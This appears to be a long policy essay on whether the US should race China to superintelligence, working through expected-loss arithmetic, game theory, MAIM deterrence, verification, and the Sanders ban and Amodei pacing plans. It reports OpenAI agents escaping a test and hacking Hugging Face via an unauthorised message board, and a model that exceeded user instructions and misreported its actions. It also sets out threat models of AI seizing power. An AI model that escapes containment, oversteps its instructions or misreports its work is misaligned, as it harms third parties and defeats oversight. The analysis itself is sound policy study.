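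### When would racing reduce the danger?

A government might accept all this and still think it should race, because a rival's victory would be so terrible. Racing lowers the expected loss only if

(fall in the chance of rival domination × its badness) > (rise in the chance of AI catastrophe × its badness).

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it doesn't build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. The American government considers any Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as bad as losing control of its own. On these numbers, building it halves the chance of disaster, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned only with national survival would do so.

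This result depends on treating domination and extinction as equally bad. To separate them, suppose that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that an American success would rule out a Chinese one. These numbers are purely illustrative. If the United States holds back, the chance of Chinese domination is 18 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent. If it goes ahead, the chance of domination is zero and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. Racing is then better only if

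18 × badness of domination > 8 × badness of catastrophe.

So racing is the better choice if a catastrophe would be less than 2.25 times as bad as domination. Someone who expects domination to mean a permanent global dictatorship, as Aschenbrenner does, might think it would be. Many others would disagree, because a conquered people, unlike an extinct species, can hope to regain its freedom. Arthur Compton, who had feared in 1942 that Germany was ahead in developing an atomic bomb, said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity by igniting the atmosphere.

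Small changes in the estimates reverse the answer. If American restraint cut the chance of China building superintelligence from 20 to 10 per cent, racing would lower the risk of domination by 9 percentage points and raise the risk of catastrophe by 9. It would be worthwhile only if domination were worse than catastrophe. The example also assumes that a country that races will win. Rendall and colleagues list losing as one of the three main dangers of racing, along with war and loss of control. A country that raced and lost would have added to the danger for nothing.

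Nobody can estimate these probabilities with much confidence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This shows that the worry is widespread among experts, but power-seeking AI might not cause a catastrophe, and surveys are weak evidence about technology that does not yet exist.

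An emergency exception therefore requires much more than a narrow advantage in this calculation. When the estimates are this uncertain, an apparent gain of a percentage point or two could easily be a mistake, and the officials and companies making the estimates may benefit from a race. Rawls thought that a "doubtful marginal gain" could not justify bombing civilians, even in 1940. The inequality also compares racing only with holding back, whereas the condition of necessity requires racing to be better than the best available alternative. If chip controls, stronger defences and continued testing would remove most of the danger of domination, the extra risk of racing would have to be justified by reducing the small danger that remains. Billions of people who never agreed to that risk would also bear it.

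### Less time for safety

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advocates underestimate the rise in the chance of catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they describe five ways AI could cause one:

- AI systems with the wrong goals could take power.
- A person or group could use obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
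- A country could start a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions could cause society to collapse.
- People could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to consider the others. If each had an independent 3 per cent chance (another illustrative number), the chance of at least one happening would be about 14 per cent. Solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems do what people intend, would directly remove only the first danger and lower that chance to about 11 per cent.

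Advocates of racing reasonably argue that slower AI development may also slow work on alignment and safety, because researchers need advanced models to study and can use them to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous. These tests are useful only if someone can stop development when the results are bad, and a country in an all-out race is unlikely to stop.

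They also point out that if a race doubles the pace of AI development, researchers can use each generation of models for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it. Unless the amount of safety research per month increases, less of it will be complete when each new level of capability arrives. A racing government could assign more researchers or AI systems to safety, but competition would push it to use most of its people and computers to make AI more capable. Some precautions, such as debating laws and negotiating agreements between governments, also take time however much labour is available.

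A rapid burst of AI self-improvement could turn the leading country's small advantage into a decisive one. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make the country more likely to lose control of its AI, and that without control the country would have no decisive advantage.

### Speed and safety in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) when they escaped from their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They were trying to get past a common test of hacking ability.

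The incident showed that a leading developer can fail to contain its own systems, and that AI agents can do harm without a hostile purpose. OpenAI did not permanently lose control of the agents, however, and Fortune (2026) reports that it later deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not think better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. It is less clear that racing caused this incident, because a slower developer might have made the same mistakes.

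After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. The company then returned to "breakneck speed", as Gangwar (2026) puts it in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models later that month.

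On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. In tests, the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done (IANS, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*).

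These decisions count against the claim that competition always makes developers abandon safety. OpenAI had strong competitors and was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it still gave up a major release. The two-week pause was also short compared with the six-to-nine-month lead over China that Sacks had claimed in June.

However, OpenAI was not in an all-out race. A government that believed China was a few weeks from a decisive advantage might have used GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, or skipped the tests that revealed its faults. Cancelling a release also removes only part of the danger, since one of the models behind the July attack had never been released.

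OpenAI has also said that its standards may depend on its rivals. In its 2025 safety framework, the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, suggesting that each team might lower its precautions a little in response to the others, and then a little more.

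### Can a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner's main answer to the danger of losing control is to use part of a healthy lead to work on safety. The race model partly supports this, because a fully informed leader's safety in the model depends on the size of its lead. OpenAI's pause is a small example of a leading developer giving up time for safety.

But how a country gets its lead matters. If the lead comes from better chips or from preventing theft, the country can use the extra time for safety work without having given up any safety to get it. A government that instead skips three months of testing to gain a three-month lead, and later spends those three months on tests, ends up with the same amount of testing, done later and on a more dangerous system. The later tests might be more informative because that system would exist to be tested, but the earlier tests might have shown that nobody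 should build it.

The leader also has to be willing to stop, and the United States was not willing to in its atomic bomb and missile programs. Rendall and colleagues say Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how his plan would end. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States reached superintelligence, and the United States would then have to pressure China into accepting a safety regime or overthrow its government. Rendall and colleagues also criticize the Trump administration for showing little concern for alignment. The September 2026 accord makes that criticism less fair, but it doesn't require anyone to use a lead for safety work.

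Another reply is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it would be better for a careful developer to do it. This can change the result of the calculation. If Chinese developers in the illustrative example had a 30 per cent chance of losing control, compared with 10 per cent for the Americans, racing would reduce the chance of domination by 14 percentage points and raise the chance of catastrophe by only 4. Racing would then be better unless a catastrophe were at least 3.5 times as bad as domination.

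This reply works only if the Americans stay careful. If haste raised their chance of losing control to 25 per cent, going ahead would add 19 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and racing would be worthwhile only if domination were the worse outcome. So the reply supports developing AI with good precautions, but not dropping them to win. It also isn't obvious that American developers are the careful ones, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Unless the winner used its power to stop everyone else, a careless country could still build a dangerous system later.

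The hardest reply to answer is that one country's restraint may not slow down the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think this certainty is unrealistic, because racing gives the rival a reason to race too, and holding back makes it less likely to. Katzke and Futerman likewise describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to.

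The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Days before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September the heads of both companies joined calls for slower development. OpenAI also says it will advocate for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Neither company has shown that one developer's pause makes another slow down.

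But restraint can be useful even if nobody copies it. When OpenAI improved the isolation of its own agents, it reduced the chance of another attack by those agents, whatever Anthropic or China was doing. A country can also make its rivals safer without slowing them down. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They suggest sharing alignment research for the same reason, since no country would benefit if its rival lost control of a superintelligence. The main drawback is that methods for making AI follow instructions may also make a rival's AI more useful.

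## What follows when both rivals claim an emergency?

Walzer developed the supreme emergency doctrine around a country fighting off an aggressor. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether the doctrine is neutral, meaning that the country's enemies could use it too. The question is more pressing for AI, because the United States and China could each see the other's program as the emergency.

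One answer is that only the side with a just cause may use the exception, which is how Lund reads Walzer. The other is that any side facing the same threat may use it. These lead to different conclusions about Germany in early 1945. As the Soviet army advanced, millions of Germans in the east were about to lose their homes for good, and Primoratz thinks the violent expulsion of a people can be grave enough to justify killing civilians. Under the second answer, Hitler's government might have had a claim to the exception, although it would still have had to show that killing civilians would help. Under the first, it had no claim because it had started the war.

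The first answer gives the more acceptable verdict on Germany but is little help before a war begins. If a just cause means resisting an attack, neither the United States nor China has one, because neither has attacked the other. If it only means having the better political system or intentions, each government will conclude that the just cause is its own.

On the neutral answer, both governments could be right to claim an emergency. An American system able to disarm China would endanger China whatever the Americans intended, and the same is true in reverse. Each government would then be permitted to drop safety constraints, and each would be in greater danger once the other did so. A government that accepts the neutral answer therefore has to judge its chance of success on the assumption that its rival will drop safety constraints too.

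Waldron reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes are so high that the circumstances that make restraint workable have broken down, not as proposing a change to the laws of war. On this reading, neither side gains a new right, and it becomes important to ask whether those circumstances have broken down and whether the rivals could restore them.

### What Washington and Beijing say

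Trump told reporters in July 2026 that "America's goal must be to dominate the future" and that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period". Greminger (2026) quotes these remarks as an example of dangerous rhetoric in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. In a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Secretary Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

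On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

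The essay argues for developing AI under firm control, rather than racing all-out or pausing. Its author wants red lines that nobody may cross, systems for monitoring and emergency response, and AI that always stays under human control. But the author also wants governments to leave industry room to experiment, and ends by comparing AI to a fast horse that people must learn to ride. The essay does not call for slower development. A July commentary on the journal's website, signed Zhong Yan, said more explicitly that refusing to develop AI must never be the response to its risks. Zhong Yan also blamed that month's escape of OpenAI's agents on the American preference for market-led development.

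The two governments make different claims. American officials mostly see the danger as a Chinese lead. Qing Yuan sees the technology itself as the danger to human survival, and criticises the United States for export controls and for putting its own security above that of others. Neither government has formally claimed a supreme emergency, but a Chinese strategist could argue for one by using the four premises of the American argument with the countries' names swapped.

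### How one country's precautions alarm the other

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make another less secure and provoke a response. The AI rivalry can produce a security dilemma in five steps, and there is some evidence for each step.

1. The United States tries to protect its lead. On the day the *Qiushi* essay came out, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips and on remote access to them.
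2. China sees an attempt to dominate. Zhou Li, writing in September, describes the $500 billion Stargate computing plan as a bid to consolidate the American advantage.
3. China tries to become self-sufficient. Bessent said it had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was building its own chip industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* notes that some analysts think earlier restrictions sped up Chinese technology in this way.
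4. Americans treat a narrow lead over China as a reason for more speed, as David Sacks did in June.
5. Each side discounts the other's warnings. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing has dismissed some American alarm about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

An emergency program would make every step worse. Secrecy would leave the rival to guess what the program could do, and waived safety rules would suggest that the program's owners expected to need it soon. Accidents would also become more dangerous. A paper published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns of situations where "failure can be mistaken for intent". If American AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether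 someone had sent them.

This explanation assumes that both countries mainly want to be safe. If one wants to dominate the other, its rival is right to be afraid, and reassurance could be a mistake.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) applies the term to military AI, since both countries would be safer if both showed restraint, but each accelerates for fear of the other. In the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order determines which game it is.

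**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China is in the same position, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back.

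**Trust dilemma**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only 3 and 5 have swapped places. A country now does best when both hold back, and it races only if it expects its rival to race, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

Which table is right depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. If they think the winner will keep control of it and could dominate everyone else, racing alone is the best outcome and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they think even a country racing alone would run a serious risk of war or loss of control, as Katzke and Futerman argue, mutual restraint is better than racing alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that including cumulative existential risks in a model of the race could create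 conditions for cooperation.

In the trust dilemma above, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do so is greater than one in three. If American leaders come to see being left behind as a catastrophe worth −10 instead of 0, they would need to be about 85 per cent sure that China will hold back before doing so themselves. Claims that a rival's victory would be the end of the country can therefore cause a race even when both sides would prefer restraint.

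In a passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments which take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also understand what they could gain by having it. He is probably right that governments tend to develop both beliefs together. But fear would push them toward a treaty and the hope of gain away from it, so the outcome depends on which is stronger.

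### A model in which pausing can pay

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues try to work out how strong the fear of losing control has to be. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses, which means halting temporarily to maximise safety. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and it has no chance of causing a catastrophe because it takes every precaution.

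A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues allow *C* to be greater than 1, so the gap between losing the race and losing control can be larger than the gap between winning the race and losing it.

The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states and on *σ*, the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. A larger *σ* makes the leader's victory less certain and corner-cutting less decisive. Let *s* be the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*, which measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. A state whose chance of winning is *p* when both choose the same policy should pause

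- against a rival that pauses, if *C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)](1 − *e*^(−*B*))(1 − *p*) − 1
- against a rival that races, if *C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)](*e*^*B* − 1)(1 − *p*) − 1.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Both race if *C* is below | Trust dilemma if *C* is between | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
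| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the first row, mutual restraint becomes stable only when the gap between defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than subordination will find that easy to accept. More uncertainty and a smaller prize both make restraint easier. In this model, a race is therefore hardest to avoid if, as an advocate of racing might insist, superintelligence is certain to come soon and will give the winner everything.

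A large gap creates another possibility, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states chose the same policy. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the other state does, and the other state races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. This supports American worries about pausing alone. But it also means the leader has less reason than its rival to take risks, whereas the American emergency argument is that the leader should take them.

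The result depends heavily on the two safety levels. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes such as extinction or permanent loss of control. Roussel and colleagues admit that such estimates are very uncertain. The assumption that a pause removes the whole risk is more doubtful, for the same reason as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Roussel and colleagues also assume that each country is a single rational player that chooses once, and that the race ends as soon as somebody wins.

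Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the evidence is American or European, so it reveals little about what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence for their claim, although an essay in a party journal is far from a decision to pause.

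### From racing to sabotage

If a rival's superintelligence would be a supreme emergency, racing is only one possible response. A government could also try to destroy the rival's project. The emergency argument may support this option better, because necessity requires the least wrongful means, and disabling a data centre could put far fewer people at risk than rushing an untested superintelligence. (Whether international law would excuse the attack is a separate matter.)

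If an American project was about to give the United States a decisive advantage, and China could not catch up or defend itself, American advocates of racing would have to accept, by their own reasoning, that China was entitled to sabotage it. They can reply that American intentions are better than Chinese ones, but China's leaders have no reason to rely on that, and the reply restricts the emergency exception to the side that considers itself just.

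In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang try to turn this danger into a form of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage it, first by covert cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position, and propose making it more stable by clarifying the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

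The proposal's one clear advantage over a race is that it gives the leading country a reason not to sprint. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, because a nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, while a state under MAIM has to strike first, based on intelligence about what a computer program may soon be able to do. The missile gap suggests how badly such judgements can go wrong. Sabotage might also only delay a project whose code and weights are stored in several places, and it would give the victim good reason to hide the next one.

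Researchers disagree about whether states would carry out the preventive attacks that MAIM threatens. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme, expecting attacks to be likely, and Burdette and colleagues at the other. MAIM will not deter much if attacks are unlikely, but if they are likely, a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended MAIM by asserting that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence. Patell and Guest criticise this defence for not considering that a state might deliberately build that trust.

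### Verification

In the trust dilemma, each country needs only reasonable confidence that the other is holding back, so even imperfect inspections could help. A sudden increase in construction of large data centres would also be a useful warning.

Inspectors would have to establish two things, and Patell and Guest think both are difficult. The first is that a country's declared advanced systems lack dangerous capabilities, or would refuse to use them. This is hard to check without revealing how the systems work. Anyone with access to a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse, so inspectors would need to know that nobody had altered the model since their last visit. The second is that the country has no undeclared systems, which might require tracking most of its computing power.

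Limits on very large new training projects would be easier to verify than promises about what existing models will do. But an agreement on such limits would have to remain effective as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

### Can a leading country reassure its rival?

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do if it expected to get powerful AI first. They use "restraint" to mean deciding not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI made this easy. The United States would exercise restraint to protect itself from a preventive attack, not to benefit China.

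They argue that a promise made now has to remain credible after AI has made the country enormously more powerful, when the penalties for breaking it that seem large today might be trivial. The country's leaders and their aims may also change, so even a sincere promise by one president is little evidence of what the next will do.

Spending money to demonstrate good intentions solves neither problem. An aggressive government would spend it too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until its system is ready. Public promises are somewhat better, since breaking them damages a country's reputation, but a country that could dominate the world might stop caring about it. Patell and Guest prefer costs that the country recovers only by keeping its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a third country and use them remotely. The host could seize or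 destroy them if the United States attacked. Patell and Guest concede that this is far outside what American officials would now consider, and that an aggressive superpower might take the chips back.

Their more practical suggestions include:

- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave
- giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action
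- ending the most secretive treatment of weapons derived from AI, so that more members of Congress know about them
- appointing officials with a record of restraint.

Each of these measures is weak alone, but they may still be useful because China is uncertain about several things at once. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance of each of three things: that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States would get it first, and that it would then use it to threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent, and measures that halved the last probability would reduce it to about 6 per cent. That might be enough to make a preventive attack look worse than waiting. The measures would not reduce the risk that the Americans lose control of the system, which would threaten China even if it trusted them completely.

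Official diplomacy has so far produced smaller steps. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. But Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. The agreement on military decisions limits how the two countries use AI but not how fast they develop it, and Bessent said competition would continue. A channel could still keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and it requires much less trust than a treaty.

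Beijing may not want formal cooperation on sensitive technology yet. A commentary on China-US Focus says many in China think it is too risky while the two countries distrust each other so deeply, and recommends limited cooperation on shared dangers. Qing Yuan similarly proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. These projects might build some confidence, but neither side would learn much from them about the other's most advanced models.

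Some measures require no trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Stronger defences can also alarm a rival if they look like preparation for a first strike, but the backup communications that Fearon recommends are much less likely to do so.

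## Could the same reasoning justify stopping AI development?

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". He meant that AI could "escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity", not that China was catching up, and he therefore wants the United States to stop building the most advanced systems. Curi (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that his prepared remarks cited warnings of extinction from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

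Sanders's argument has the same form as the argument for racing: a catastrophe is close, and the country must do something drastic that it would not do in normal times. He did not invoke the supreme emergency doctrine, though. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency.

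### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The drastic measure is a bill that Sanders introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition is closer to what most people call AGI. The bill's pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the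 department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before each public release.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also use international agreements and export controls to keep other countries from building one.

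Sanders and Casar say they are holding the AI companies to their promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Anthropic weakened its promise in February. Some of the companies' employees support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who says that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

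The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump could veto it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that in the week the bill was introduced, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar has since suggested a narrower bill that he thinks some Republicans might support. It would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

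### Amodei's plan to slow down

Dario Amodei also wants AI companies to slow down, but he opposes a halt. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI has been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

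He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models are a different matter. If companies had an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
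2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because agreements among competitors can be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under the plan, American companies slow down together, so none falls behind the others. Protecting the American lead over China is harder. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese developers keep theirs. After a year, the Americans have made six months' worth of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead is down to three months. After eighteen months the lead is gone, and the slowdown has given the Americans nine extra months in total, less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

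To gain more time without falling behind, the United States would have to slow China as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei therefore proposes both talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". An American slowdown might also slow Chinese developers somewhat, since some of them train their models on American models' answers. But the plan cannot guarantee both a long delay and a safe lead unless the controls work well or China agrees to slow down.

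In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also asks for a law requiring companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement and would control the overall pace of development.

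So Amodei accepts much of the argument about a rival but draws a different conclusion from most advocates of racing. He wants to preserve the American lead while companies work on safety, and he doesn't think the lead justifies doing less of that work.

### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that Amodei should be the one to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei is probably sincere but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way.

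Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator who depends on Anthropic for access and earns a fraction of what its staff earn will probably apply for a job there. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

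The November essay partly answers Karpf, since it calls for laws and not just promises. Even in September, Amodei wanted governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's first step. But Karpf also objects to letting the industry shape those laws, and a rule that makes every company copy Anthropic's existing practices would burden Anthropic least. This is a reason for Congress to write the rules itself and pay the evaluators from public funds, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

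Companies that say they must race have interests too. OpenAI stood to gain billions in public money from Altman's 2017 story about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project." Whichever emergency a company describes, it makes sense to ask what the company would gain if the government believed the claim.

### Gravity, imminence and necessity

Human extinction would be worse than anything a rival's victory is likely to bring. It would meet Walzer's standard because it would end every political community, and Rawls's because it would end civilised life everywhere. Advocates of racing have to show that a victorious rival would massacre or enslave people, and they seldom try to.

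But Sanders mixes this danger with many lesser ones, including threats to jobs, privacy and children's emotional well-being, which are good subjects for legislation but come nowhere near a supreme emergency. Only permanent loss of control meets that standard. Amodei's botnet would fall short of it, though it would be a disaster for the economy.

Sanders admits that the experts he cites may be mistaken, but answers that he "would rather be safe than sorry" (quoted in Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That answer isn't enough to justify stopping, because an advocate of racing could say the same about China. General Groves reasoned in much the same way when he refused to accept that there was no German bomb. The argument is good only if stopping because of a false fear would do much less harm than continuing despite a true one.

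The evidence that the danger is imminent is stronger for stopping AI development than for racing. China has not overtaken the United States, and Trump said in September that America was ahead "by a lot", but OpenAI's agents did escape. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its own research. If Amodei's forecast is right, the more dangerous swarm could arrive between March and September 2027, and a bill that Congress takes up in January might come too late.

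Even so, a swarm could damage the internet without ending humanity, and nobody has a comparable date for a swarm that would end humanity. Compton also had a date for the German bomb, which Germany never built. Anyone who relies on a forecast like this should say what evidence would show it was wrong.

Necessity is the weakest part of the case for a complete halt, because several milder measures, including Amodei's plan and Casar's narrower bill, are available and largely untried. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long wanted a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

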